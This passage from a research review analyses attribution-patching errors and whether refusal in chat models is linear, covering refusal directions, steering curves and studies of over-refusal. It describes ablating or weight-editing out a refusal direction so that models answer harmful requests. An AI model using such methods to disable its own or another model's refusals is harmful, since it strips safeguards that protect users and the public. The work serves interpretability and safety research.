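| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
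| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Numbers, GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Numbers, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
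| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

These errors are much larger than the 4% to 5% for typical heads, so the estimates tend to be worst for the components that matter most. The choice of output score explains only part of the error. Zhang and Wang used the log-probability of the correct token, which flattens as the model becomes certain. On a set of neurons in Pythia-410M, using the raw logit instead reduced the error from 40.9% to 33.3%.

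A single curvature step reduced the error in every row except name-copying in Pythia-410M, where it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the expansion around the starting point breaks down. Adding a third-order term also failed there.

Their remedy is to split the patch into K smaller steps and recompute the gradient and the curvature at the start of each. The bound on the remainder then falls in proportion to 1/K². In the gate example with a steepness of 10, five steps give −7.95, close to the true −7.89. In Pythia-410M, they brought the error down to 18%, slightly below the 22% error without correction, and using more than ten steps helped little.

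Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, so it is odd that the error on this task was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On factual completion, five curvature steps removed only 6% to 23% of the original error. The output may change too abruptly along these paths for 35 points to sample it properly, as with the steepest gates above. Alternatively, some of the measured error may have a source other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the effect the gradients estimate and the effect the exact patches measure. The results don't show which explanation is right. Until someone plots the output along these paths, the large factual errors are weak evidence for thresholds.

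The correction was useful in some cases. In GPT-2, an attention head in the fifth layer that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on name-copying, at 0.765. The first-order estimate was only 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. One curvature step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. A researcher who exactly patched only the top twenty heads on the first-order list would have missed this head, although its reliability score of 1.32 correctly flagged the first-order estimate as unreliable.

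### How far to trust the warning

The reliability score catches most large errors but also flags many estimates with smaller ones. Zhang and Wang tested a cutoff of 0.3 on a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Components above the cutoff made up 40% of the sample and included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the components above the cutoff had errors that large. These figures imply that about 580 of the 3,600 estimates were off by more than half and that the cutoff missed about 65 of them.

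The score performed much better without the quarter of components that had the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. Correcting only the flagged components can also save a lot of computation. On name-copying in GPT-2, a cutoff of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component and took 28% of the computation.

The reliability score is less dependable for a hidden gate, because it uses the slope and curvature only at the starting point. For the gate with a steepness of 20, if s also adds 0.5s to the log-odds by another route, moving s from 1 to 0 changes the log-odds by −8.5. The first-order estimate is −0.51, almost all from the other route, and the curvature term is −0.07. The reliability score is therefore 0.14, so the estimate would count as trustworthy at a cutoff of 0.3 even though it is 17 times too small.

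Without the other route, the score would be 10 and the component would stand out. Real components usually affect the output through many routes, so the diluted case seems more realistic. A low score is therefore good evidence that the output is nearly linear close to the current activation, but little evidence about whether it jumps further away.

### Local and downstream bends

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. In three models, they compared the curvature of the final output with the curvature of each neuron's own activation function. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for the local curvature produced errors above 750%, far larger than the errors without a correction.

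The conclusion is convincing for attention heads. Each head's output was patched after the softmax, so all the remaining nonlinearity is downstream. This also explains why a correction like the one in AtP*, which recomputes the softmax, can't remove all of the error.

The evidence is weaker for neurons. The local formula tested, ½f″(z)δ², where z is the neuron's input and f its activation function, leaves out how strongly the model's output depends on the neuron. By the chain rule, the neuron's own curvature contributes f″(z) multiplied by that dependence, which can be large, small or negative. A formula without this factor would do badly even if all of the curvature came from inside the neuron.

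Measurements in Pythia-2.8B suggest that much of the first-order error comes from approximating the neurons' activation function by a straight line. The median error was 35.4% when the approximation started from the neurons' inputs and 6.2% when it started from their outputs. In that model, a neuron's output depends only on its own input, so replacing either one has the same true effect, and the gap must come from the activation function. A researcher can avoid most of this error without extra computation by patching neurons after their activation function.

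Recomputing a gate exactly removes most of the error if the gate is the next operation after the patched activation, but no calculation confined to the patched component will detect a gate further downstream.

### Correcting an estimate or measuring the effect

Exact patching is an alternative to all these corrections, and it takes less computation than one might expect. For one component, exact patching takes one forward run, the curvature correction takes a forward run and two backward passes, and integrated gradients with ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so estimating each head's effect with ten-point integrated gradients takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimate that this requires about 25 days of GPU time per task. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward runs per prompt.

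A gradient-based correction can therefore save time only if one pass covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe computing Hδ with δ covering all components, then reading off each component's part. That part includes the component's own curvature, but also terms for its interactions with every other component that δ changes. These interactions play no role when a researcher patches the component alone. The version of integrated gradients that saves compute by moving all components together has a similar problem.

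Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured the interaction terms for the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on name-copying. For a typical head, the combined size of the interaction terms was 77 times the size of the head's own curvature.

Zhang and colleagues propose using exact patches to correct the estimates instead. Their method relies on the observation that first-order errors on a prompt often lean in the same direction. For each layer, it works as follows:

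1. Rank all neurons by the size of their first-order estimates and divide the list into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight randomly chosen neurons from each group exactly, 64 in all, and find the median difference between the exact and estimated effects.
3. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates exactly.
4. Add the median difference to the estimates of all the other neurons.

They compared this with other methods on Gemma-2-9B, where a layer has 14,336 neurons. All the methods below except the first and last corrected or measured 256 of those neurons. The error shown for each method is its summed errors divided by the summed true effects, and times are in seconds per layer.

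| Method | Names, error | Names, time | Facts, error | Facts, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate only | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches on the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One curvature step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five curvature steps | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 | 1.76% | 146.6 |
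| Sampled correction and exact patches | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches on every neuron | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

Applying five curvature steps to 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. If a researcher already suspects a particular component, it makes more sense to patch it than to refine the estimate.

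The errors are also far smaller than those in the earlier table, partly because the denominator is different and now adds up the effects of a whole layer. Another reason is that patching a single neuron has only a small effect on the model, and a linear approximation works well for small changes. For ordinary neurons on ordinary tasks, the first-order estimate seems good enough.

The effect of the shift depends on which components are measured. Zhang and colleagues tried taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, which removes the need for a separate sample. The shift then made results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on name-copying in Gemma-2-9B. Neurons with large estimates have unusual errors, so their median error does not represent the other neurons well.

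A second version of the method learns each attention head's typical error from 50 prompts and uses it to correct estimates on later prompts. For effects averaged over prompts, this cut the error on factual completion by 75% to 79% without any exact patches on the new prompts. On name-copying in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the error by 52%. The learning stage had measured mainly heads with large estimates, and their errors probably didn't represent the average.

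These corrections improve the average estimate, but an auditor looking for one dangerous component cares about the worst estimate, so they are little help with a rare gate. The median is insensitive to outliers by design, so a single neuron with a huge hidden effect leaves the correction unchanged. A neuron near the bottom of the ranking has a 0.45% chance of being among the 64 sampled. The version that learns across prompts has the same weakness, since it rarely measures heads with small slopes. On factual completion, it had exact measurements for only 13% to 18% of heads.

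### A threshold with no slope

Sparse autoencoders are a real example of the last row of the gate table. Many use a rule called TopK, which scores every feature, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and sets the rest to zero. A feature just below the cutoff has a value and slope of zero, but if its score rises slightly, its value jumps.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M using public autoencoders, most of which keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token. Removing one feature at one layer changed which features were kept at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard attribution graph omits these changes because it holds the original selection fixed.

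In one pair of layers, the graph's predictions of how the next layer's features would change had a median relative error of 0.739, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. Li then used the same gradients to predict every feature's new score, including features below the cutoff, and applied the TopK rule again, which reduced the error to 0.121. For autoencoders without a fixed cutoff, where a feature's value rises continuously from zero, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. So the gradients were mostly accurate, and the large error came from the jump in a feature's value at the cutoff.

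This result may support the case against linear methods less strongly than it appears to. Li wrote the predicted features back into the model and checked how well they predicted its preference between singular and plural verbs. The more accurate feature predictions did worse, with an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

An autoencoder captures only part of an activation. When one feature switched on and another switched off, the uncaptured part also changed and cancelled much of the jump, so the model's own activation changed much less than the autoencoder's features did. The sharp threshold therefore came mostly from the autoencoder.

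The same thing could happen with refusal. If a "harmful request" feature switches on abruptly as a prompt changes, the abrupt change may occur in the model itself or only in the autoencoder. Checking whether the refusal log-odds jump at the same point would show which.

The test covered one grammatical task in a very small model, so it doesn't show that feature thresholds are generally harmless. But Zhang and Wang got a compatible result in GPT-2. They estimated the effects on name-copying of about 2,500 autoencoder features at each of two layers, and the first-order estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. The output depended almost linearly on each feature, even though these autoencoders also have thresholds.

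### What this means for refusal

These experiments tested name-copying, factual completion, number comparison, grammar and code documentation, but not refusal. In those tasks, the score concerns the next token, and the two prompts often differ by a word or two. A harmful request and a harmless one may differ more, which would make δ larger. Refusal also comes from later training, and there is no strong reason to assume that its nonlinearity resembles that of name-copying.

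The results support the premise that a slope can inaccurately estimate the effect of a finite change. The errors run from under 2% of a layer's total effect to more than half the range of true effects, depending on the component, the patch and the task. The results don't show that the errors are large for refusal. Establishing that would require directly comparing estimated and exact effects on refusal log-odds.

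Such a test would take little compute for attention heads. Zhang and colleagues needed about 0.009 seconds per exact patch on Qwen3-8B. At that speed, patching all 1,152 heads on 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts would take under nine minutes, or somewhat more if the prompts were longer. The test needs patches in both directions because a gate can be flat on the refusing side and steep on the complying side. The most informative heads would be those with a slope near zero and a large exact effect. Finding several would make rankings by slope unreliable for refusal. Even if there were none, slopes could still mislead for smaller components or when several components change at once.

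## What a refusal direction shows about linearity

Researchers can make many chat models refuse by adding one fixed vector to their activations, and stop them from refusing by removing the component along that vector. This is probably the best objection to the case against linear approximation. If refusal were a switch that linear methods misjudge, it would be surprising if such simple linear edits controlled it so well.

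The objection runs together three claims. They often hold together, but only one of them says anything about first-order estimates.

### Representation, control and response

**Linear representation** means that some direction separates the cases. There is a vector w and a cutoff b such that, for an activation x, w·x is above b when the request is harmful and below b when it is harmless. This would fail if, for example, the harmful activations formed a shell around a ball of harmless ones, because no flat boundary could separate the two groups.

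A separating direction alone is weak evidence. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate almost any 256 activations, even if the labels are random. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) therefore compares its probes (classifiers that read a concept from activations) with "null probes", which show how accurate a classifier can be by itself.

**Linear control** means that moving activations along a direction changes the behaviour. A direction can separate the cases without controlling the behaviour, for instance if later layers never use it. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, show a related gap between activations and behaviour. They don't refuse harmful prompts, but Arditi and colleagues found that the models' activations on these prompts aligned strongly with the refusal direction from the matching chat model.

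The direction that best detects a concept may also differ from the one that best changes it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment. In every model it tested, the direction that classified a concept best wasn't the one that steered it best.

**Linear response** means that the change in behaviour is proportional to the strength of the push. If F is the refusal log-odds, then F(x + c·r) − F(x) = k·c, with the same k for every strength c in the range of interest. A first-order estimate depends on this claim, which can be false even when the other two are true.

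Suppose an activation's component along the refusal direction, s, lies between 0 and 1 on harmless prompts and between 3 and 4 on harmful ones. Suppose also that the refusal log-odds are −6 whenever s is below 2 and +6 whenever it is above 2. The direction then separates the prompts perfectly, and adding 3 to s makes the model refuse every harmless prompt, while setting s to 0 makes it answer every harmful one. But the slope of the log-odds with respect to s is zero at every prompt, so the first-order estimate of both changes is zero, while the true changes are +12 and −12.

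Now compare a model whose log-odds are 4s − 8, which is a straight line. Its log-odds also cross zero at s = 2, so with single-token replies and greedy decoding, the two models would refuse exactly the same prompts at every steering strength. Only the log-odds tell them apart. For a harmless prompt at s = 0, this is what each model gives:

| Push along the direction | Log-odds with a threshold | Log-odds with a linear response |
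|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −8 |
| 1 | −6 | −4 |
| 1.5 | −6 | −2 |
| 3 | +6 | +4 |

A linear response implies control, provided that k isn't zero and the response stays linear over a large enough range. It doesn't imply representation, because a model could respond in proportion to a push along a direction even if its activations along that direction never varied between ordinary prompts.

### The original evidence for one direction

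In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To find each model's refusal direction, they took 128 harmful instructions from three collections of test prompts and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. They computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets, r, at each layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, which gave many candidate vectors for each model.

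To choose one, they tested the vectors on another 32 prompts of each kind and looked for the one whose removal lowered the refusal log-odds most. The vector also had to induce refusal when added, and its removal had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where an edit might simply block words like "I" that open a refusal.

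They then either added r at one layer and every token position or ablated it at every layer and position. Llama-3 8B refused 95% of 100 harmful requests without intervention and 1% with ablation. A separate classifier judged 97% of its replies safe without intervention and 15% with ablation. On the 32 harmful prompts used for selection, the average refusal log-odds after ablation ranged from −4.2 in Qwen 72B to −14.4 in Gemma 2B. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests that they normally answered.

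These results are strong evidence of linear control, at least in the chat models of 2023 and 2024, but they provide very little evidence about linear response. Ablation has no adjustable strength, and Arditi and colleagues added r only at its full length. Each harmful prompt therefore has one measurement before the edit and one after it, and a straight line and a step fit those two points equally well. The procedure also selected each vector for its effect on refusal, so it was a search for control. Arditi and colleagues call the work "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the direction.

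Even the claim about control has exceptions in their data. They made the ablation permanent by editing the model's weights. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but only 22.6% with Llama-2's default system prompt, which includes instructions to avoid harmful content. The rate for Qwen 7B barely changed when they gave it the same prompt. Something besides the component along r̂ must therefore affect refusal in Llama-2.

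None of the 13 models writes out its reasoning before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that in models that do, the written reasoning makes steering less effective unless the model can rewrite it.

### Where to put zero

Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, which assumes that zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) pointed out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that there is no reason for this to be true. Typical activations often lie far from the origin, and the normal level of a behaviour is rarely zero.

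Suppose the average component along the direction is 5 on harmless prompts and 8 on harmful ones. Ablation moves a typical harmful prompt from 8 to 0, which overshoots the harmless average by 5. Marshall and colleagues instead measure from a reference point v₀, usually the mean harmless activation, and replace ablation with

x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂ + (r̂·v₀)r̂.

In the example, this moves the prompt from 8 to 5. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, which here is the last term.

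The distinction also affects first-order estimates. With the same curvature, the second-order term is about seven times as large for a move of 8 as for a move of 3. An estimate that looks bad for ablation might therefore be quite good for a move to the harmless average.

In RWKV v5, a recurrent network, ordinary ablation made the model write nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. The correction probably matters less in some other models. Arditi and colleagues measured how well Llama-3 8B still predicted its own ordinary replies to harmless prompts. Its loss, where lower is better, rose only from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation, but to 0.441 when they subtracted r. This would make sense if zero lay near the harmless average in that model, because ablation would then barely move harmless activations, while subtraction would push them well past that average.

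In the paper by Marshall and colleagues, the affine function describes how strongly an activation expresses the refusal direction. The paper's title is easy to misread as a claim about how likely the model is to refuse. That likelihood depends on the strength of the refusal direction through all the later layers, and could still change abruptly as the strength changes.

Marshall and colleagues also proposed a fuller edit that gives every activation the same component along r. A setting of 0 puts that component at the harmless average, and a setting of 1 puts it at the harmful average. They tried this on ten models, including Llama 3 70B. If refusal depended only on that component, harmful and harmless prompts would have the same probability of refusal at each setting. In Llama 3 8B, the two probabilities were closer than with plain addition, but they matched closely only at settings of about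 −0.5 and 1.5.

So other parts of the activation also affect refusal. This doesn't show that the response is non-linear. If a harmful prompt added a constant to the log-odds, the two log-odds lines would be parallel, and the probabilities would differ most in the middle and converge at both ends, as they did here. Different thresholds for different prompts could produce a similar pattern.

### Cones of directions

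Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. The probability of refusal had to rise monotonically with steering strength, and ablating the direction had to make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

The first property is much weaker than proportionality. A hard threshold satisfies it, since the refusal rate never falls if it is 0% up to some strength and 100% beyond it. We therefore can't infer the shape of the response from the fact that a direction is a refusal direction in this sense.

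They found cones of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. A cone is the set of all combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ in which the b's are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative, since a negative value would push against refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, though the least effective directions got worse as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

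A perfectly linear response can produce a cone, so finding more than one refusal direction is not evidence against linearity. Suppose the refusal log-odds are x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 54, where each x is the activation's component along one of five orthogonal directions. On a harmful prompt where each x is 12, the log-odds are +6. Ablating any one of the five directions lowers them to −6, and ablating any other direction in the cone lowers them at least as much. On a harmless prompt where each x is 9.6, the log-odds are −6, and adding 12 along any of the five directions raises them to +6.

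A gate that opens only when all five inputs are present could give the same results. A researcher could distinguish it from the linear model by ablating two directions together and measuring the log-odds. They would fall to −18 under the linear model but only to −6 under the gate, because ablating one direction is enough to close it.

Newer results also fit the idea that different directions can give similar control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal. These directions share a large component and have broadly similar steering effects. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared a direction for refusing unsafe requests with one for declining questions the model can't answer. Adding either one generally raised the refusal rate, most in Llama models and least in Gemma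 models. The choice of direction affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

### Right angles don't guarantee independence

Two directions at right angles do not necessarily control refusal independently. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. When they ablated either direction, later activations aligned less with the other one too, even though removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves its component along the other unchanged.

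They attribute this to the network's non-linear transformations, but a linear layer could produce the same result by reading the component along v and adding a copy along r. Suppose both components start at 1, the layer adds a copy of v's component to r's, and the output is the sum of the two final components, which is 3. Ablating either v or r everywhere lowers the output by 2. Ablating both lowers it by 3, not 4, because each separate effect includes the copied part. Adding up the effects of separate interventions can therefore give the wrong total even when the network is linear.

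Wollschläger and colleagues then defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. They added this condition to the search and found several refusal directions that approximately met it. Ablating any one of these produced harmful answers more often than ablating random vectors did, although directions found later in the search worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together produced harmful answers more often still, with diminishing returns after four.

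They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that the directions don't affect one another's alignment with the activations. Two such directions could still feed the same gate, so the effect of one would depend on the state of the other. The rising success rate doesn't rule this out, because prompts may differ in how close they are to flipping.

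### How many dimensions steering needs

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* examines how many directions are enough to steer refusal, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues examined how many exist. It calls a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if a space spanned by t directions can reliably induce and suppress it, fewer directions work less well, and adding more helps little. The paper tests spaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using three methods to find the directions.

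One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests in both models. All three ways of choosing the direction worked in Qwen, and two worked in Llama. This agrees with both Arditi et al. and Wollschläger et al., since one direction can be enough even when there are many to choose from.

Even five dimensions were not enough to reliably control refusals when an instruction told the model to refuse everything. Ablation had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Directions that suppressed safety refusals had little effect on these instructed refusals.

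However, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were also computed differently. For safety refusals, they came from activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had replied. For the other kind, they came from activations at the end of finished replies that either refused or helped. The second set may partly represent having just refused, so ablating it could be less effective at preventing a refusal. The experiment also set the ablated components to zero, so some of Qwen's incoherence may be the problem that Marshall and colleagues described.

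The number of dimensions doesn't measure linearity, since both the threshold example above and the straight line beside it can be steered along one dimension. The study reports results for addition only at the layer and strength that worked best on a validation set, so it doesn't show what happens at weaker strengths.

### A non-linear feature for refusal

These studies all edit activations along straight lines. In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) asked whether a single curved feature could control refusal better. A linear feature is an activation's position along a direction, and a curved feature is its position in a coordinate system that can bend. Kim measured success with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully a model's replies provide the help requested in 313 harmful prompts.

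| Intervention | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One non-linear feature | 0.813 | 0.760 |
| The same method, restricted to a linear feature | 0.010 | 0.072 |
| Linear edits at many places in the model | 0.689 | 0.415 |

Kim concludes that a non-linear feature governs refusal in these models. If this is right, it would be an important example, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no known pretrained language model stored a causal variable in a non-linear form.

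The large gap between the first two rows shows that the bend mattered for this method. It doesn't show that linear control fails, because the established linear methods, including the one from Arditi and colleagues, scored about as well as the non-linear feature when they edited far more of the model's activations.

"One-dimensional" also means different things for linear and non-linear features. Changing a linear feature moves every activation in the same direction, but an equal change in one coordinate of a curved system can move different activations in different directions. The non-linear feature may therefore have worked better partly because changing it could edit the activations differently for each prompt.

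More generally, a successful non-linear map may reflect the power of the map more than anything the model has learned. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests that use a map to locate part of a model's internal state, swap that part, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any neural network and any algorithm, some sufficiently complex map will match the two. They also found maps that passed the test perfectly for the name-copying task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

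Kim's partial answer to this is that the method worked well at some layers and poorly at others, so the map wasn't powerful enough to succeed everywhere. That makes it more likely that the feature reflects something in the model, though building a route to compliance with a flexible map could also be easier at some layers than at others.

The result has limited implications for first-order estimates, because Kim compared methods at one setting of the feature and didn't trace how refusal changes as the feature approaches that setting. Whether the feature is straight or curved doesn't determine whether the log-odds of refusal change smoothly or jump.

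### Curved clusters and response

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) made the most direct claim that refusal is non-linear. They recorded activations on harmful and harmless prompts in six small models, the largest with about three billion parameters, and reduced the activations to a few dimensions in three ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are non-linear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

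To measure how well the two kinds of prompt separated, the researchers compared the average distance within each group with the average distance between groups. A score of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and −1 means very strong separation. For each model and method, they reported the score from the best layer. These scores were −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA, −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. They concluded from these results that refusal is non-linear and multidimensional.

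The scores don't support that conclusion. The two kinds of prompt can form long, parallel stripes of points that a straight line separates perfectly, but the score will be poor because the average distance within each stripe is large. A method that gathers neighbours into compact clumps will improve the score without revealing any curved boundary. PCA is also at a disadvantage because it ignores the labels and can discard the direction that separates the groups. A fairer test would train a linear and a non-linear classifier on the full activations and compare them on new prompts.

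The labels are also a problem. Hildebrandt and colleagues grouped prompts by whether they were harmful, not by whether the model refused them, and models may represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Even a sound demonstration of curved clusters would show only where activations lie. The response to a push depends on what the later layers do with an activation. Harmful and harmless activations could lie on two curved sheets while the log-odds changed linearly in every direction, or they could form two round clusters with a sharp threshold between them, as in the example at the start.

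Curvature might still matter indirectly. If a model's activations normally lie on a curved surface, moving an activation in a straight line can take it off that surface into a region that ordinary prompts never reach, where the model may respond differently. To check this, researchers would have to measure distances in the original activation space, because t-SNE and UMAP distort them.

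## How refusal rates change with steering strength

The first premise of the case against linear approximation is that small internal changes can flip a model between refusing and complying, while most changes don't affect whether it refuses. If so, refusal rates should change little at low steering strengths and then sharply over a narrow range. Researchers can test this by adding the same vector at several strengths and counting refusals.

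Four studies have measured how refusal rates change with steering strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steered along its eleven refusal directions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a single autoencoder feature, and *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) compared hundreds of features. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applied the same vectors in chat and in agents that use tools. A fifth study, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), looked at other behaviours but scored the coherence of the text separately, which also matters for refusal.

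| What the researchers steered | Models | Prompts per point | Strengths | Judge | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven refusal directions | Gemma-2-9B | 100 harmful, 100 benign | 10 to 100 | WildGuard, a trained classifier | Rises, then levels off near 100% |
| One refusal feature per model | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 200 to 945 | 0 to above 0.5 | List of stock phrases | Rises, peaks at 0.3 to 0.5, falls to near zero |
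| Hundreds of features, one at a time | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0.25 to 20 | List of stock phrases | Summarised as the strength that adds ten points |
| Vectors in chat and in agents | Six models, 3 to 12 billion parameters | Up to 200 | Highest value from 13 to 4,096, depending on the model | Combined yes-or-no score | S-shaped, with one that rises and collapses |
| Fifty traits, styles and personas | Llama 3.1 8B | Average over many questions | 1 to 20 | GPT-4.1 | Trait score rises and falls, coherence only falls |

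Strengths can't be compared across rows because each study and model has its own unit. Each curve is an average over prompts, so a sudden jump would be evidence of a switch, but a gradual rise wouldn't rule one out.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed each direction from 32 prompts of one kind, such as requests for help with a crime or requests too incomplete to answer, and 32 benign prompts. The directions differ a lot. Typical pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and several pairs are close to 0. These are the percentages of benign prompts that Gemma-2-9B refused under six of them:

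| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | 29 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Help with crimes | 22 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| General safety | 25 | 59 | 99 | 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 24 | 38 | 66 | 97 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 22 | 38 | 69 | 96 |
| Incomplete requests | 20 | 38 | 47 | 88 |

The directions look almost interchangeable at strength 100, but at strength 60 their over-refusal rates range from 47% to 100%. The paper notes that comparing directions at the highest strength hides differences that are clear at moderate strengths.

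It also argues that every direction gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing benign ones. Its results are consistent with this, since the crime direction at strength 30 and the "human" direction at strength 60 both produced 66% over-refusal, with 98% and 100% refusal of harmful requests respectively. This is a weak test, though, because the model already refused 89% to 97% of harmful requests at strength 10 under every direction, which left little room for the directions to differ.

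So the directions differ mainly in how much steering strength they need to cause refusal. The "human" direction needed less than twice as much strength as the general safety direction to reach a 66% refusal rate. Its cosine with the safety direction is 0.23, so it would have needed about four times as much if only their shared component mattered. This suggests that the "human" direction also causes refusal in some other way.

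The refusal rates at low steering strengths are uncertain. According to the paper, the unsteered model refuses half of the benign prompts by construction, yet the model refused only 20% to 29% at strength 10. Steering towards refusal shouldn't make a model refuse less, so the two figures probably weren't measured the same way. The weak-steering figures for Llama-3-8B have a similar problem, because the reported accuracy without steering is 71% but the stated refusal rates imply 59%. The data therefore can't show whether the curves are flat near zero, which is the region that matters most for a slope taken on the unsteered model.

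The directions differed much more in their effects when ablated than when added. Ablating any one of the eleven directions in Gemma turned at most 14% of refusals into non-refusals, while ablating the best direction from a different selection of prompts did so for 81%. (The main table lists the 81% under a direction built from all eleven kinds of prompt, but the appendix lists it under one built another way and gives the direction from all eleven an average of 46%.) Adding enough of almost any refusal-related direction makes the model refuse, even if its ordinary refusals barely depend on that direction.

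The direction also changed the reason given for refusing, which a yes-or-no refusal rate does not measure. In a test on 25 harmful prompts, Gemma's refusals all cited safety or ethics under the professional-advice direction and all cited the model's own limitations under the "human" direction.

### A peak followed by a collapse

He et al. picked one feature in each Qwen3 model that was active during a sample refusal, and added its direction at every token position except the first. At the best strengths, Qwen3-4B refused 95% of the unsafe prompts in the XSTest test set, up from 69%. It also refused 52% of the safe ones, up from 3%. On unsafe prompts from another test set, WildGuard, refusals rose only from 41% to 55%. Beyond a strength of about 0.5, refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero.

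This fall doesn't show that the model began to comply. The judge counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of twelve stock phrases, so garbled text wouldn't count as a refusal. He et al. attribute the collapse to disruption of the model's internal representations, but they didn't measure whether the replies were coherent.

In a control experiment, steering Qwen3-4B with a random feature reduced its refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts to 2%. A random feature is unlikely to encode a willingness to help with harmful requests, so the simplest explanation is that steering damaged the model's output.

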